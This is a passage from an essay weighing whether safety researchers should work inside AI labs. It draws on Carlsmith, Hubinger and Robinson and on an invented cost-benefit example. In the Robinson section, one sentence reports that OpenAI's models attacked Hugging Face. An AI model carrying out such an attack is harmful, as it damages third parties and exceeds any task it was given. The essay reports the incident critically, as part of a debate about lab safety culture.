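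One reader complained that the post reads like a complete case against taking the job, and that Carlsmith ignored campaigning for a treaty to restrain all the labs. Carlsmith had in fact discussed working for such restraint from outside the labs. He thinks people need to learn how to make AI safe as well as slow it down, and that a lab can help with both.

In the comments on another copy of Carlsmith's post, one reader asked why somebody with influence over a model's safety would accept shares that might lose value if he found the model unsafe. An Anthropic employee answered that he had never noticed his own shares affecting his judgement, and someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the decision under review, partly because he could give money away and partly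 for his and his family's security. He had also negotiated the freedom to publish his views without the company's approval, except about his work there. These precautions make his claim to influence more credible, though refusing the shares would have made it more credible still.

### Hubinger stays and Robinson leaves

Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning in September 2026 but stayed at Anthropic, which he says has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the risks from current models low. His staying is consistent with these views. If the greatest danger is still to come and nobody knows how to prevent it, someone who might find out has a reason to keep trying. However, the danger he describes makes it harder for him, or anyone who agrees with him, to justify work that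 brings the dangerous models closer.

Hubinger's candour is a small example of influence, since an outsider who said the same would have been easier to ignore. It also shows that Anthropic's staff can contradict a reassuring picture of the company and keep their jobs. It is harder to know whether they can change what the company builds.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He said the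 failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and cited the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. He wanted labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

Robinson's job illustrates a problem for the argument from influence. Outsiders learn about a model's dangers from its safety report, but writing the report is also part of how a company prepares to launch the model. Writing it well may make the launch safer, easier to defend, or both. Robinson evidently came to think that better reports couldn't make up for a culture that moved too fast.

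A company can also limit its safety staff without overruling them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on keeping very advanced AI under control. The team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarised. Anyone who joined because of that promise would have had good reason to reconsider. Both this case and Robinson's suggest judging safety staff's influence by what the company has already done for them, though neither shows that such influence always fails.

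### An invented comparison

Suppose Ingrid can work on safety inside a lab or for an independent research group. The figures below are changes in the chance of a catastrophe, in percentage points. They are invented, and far larger than one person could normally expect to make.

| | Inside the lab | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Danger removed | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Danger added | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Net reduction | 0.1 | 0.15 |

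Ingrid's job inside the lab does more good than harm, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points less than the alternative would. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that difference is equivalent to about 4 million lives. A strict consequentialist would tell her to leave. Other people think we may choose a job that isn't the most useful one available, as a doctor may work in her home town instead of wherever patients need her most. But the doctor doesn't endanger anyone by staying at home, whereas Ingrid adds 0.2 points of danger inside the lab. Elsewhere she would add only a quarter as much and achieve a greater net reduction. She would need a good reason to stay, and the strangers who bear the danger are unlikely to accept higher pay as one.

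The arguments about replacement and influence matter because they can change the figures. Suppose Ingrid's replacement in the inside job would remove only 0.05 points and add 0.25. By taking the job herself, Ingrid removes 0.25 more and adds 0.05 less, a total difference of 0.3, which is twice what she would achieve outside. But if her replacement would remove 0.2 and add 0.15, she makes a difference of only 0.05 and should probably go elsewhere. If the original figures leave out her influence on the leadership, and that influence would remove another 0.1 points, the inside job removes a net 0.2, compared with 0.15 outside.

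So only the argument about doing more good than harm succeeds, provided that Ingrid compares the job with her best alternative and that the people she endangers also benefit. Replacement and influence are reasons to expect a better result, so they can't justify the work if the result isn't better. Double effect rules out using harm as a means, but it can't show that the good is large enough. Nobody can estimate these quantities to a twentieth of a percentage point, so Ingrid will have to rely on rougher evidence, such as whether the company would have paid for her project anyway and whether it has ever accepted her advice when doing so hurt its business.

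Ingrid's job title plays no part in this calculation. She has to count the danger she adds to show that she does more good than harm, so her title doesn't exclude that danger from consideration the way Linda Keen's office excluded the shortage of isotopes. An engineer with another title can make the same argument if the facts support it. If Ruth keeps the most dangerous virology papers out of the training data, and another engineer would have left them in, her work on pretraining may do more for safety than a project of Ingrid's that mainly helps the company sell its model.
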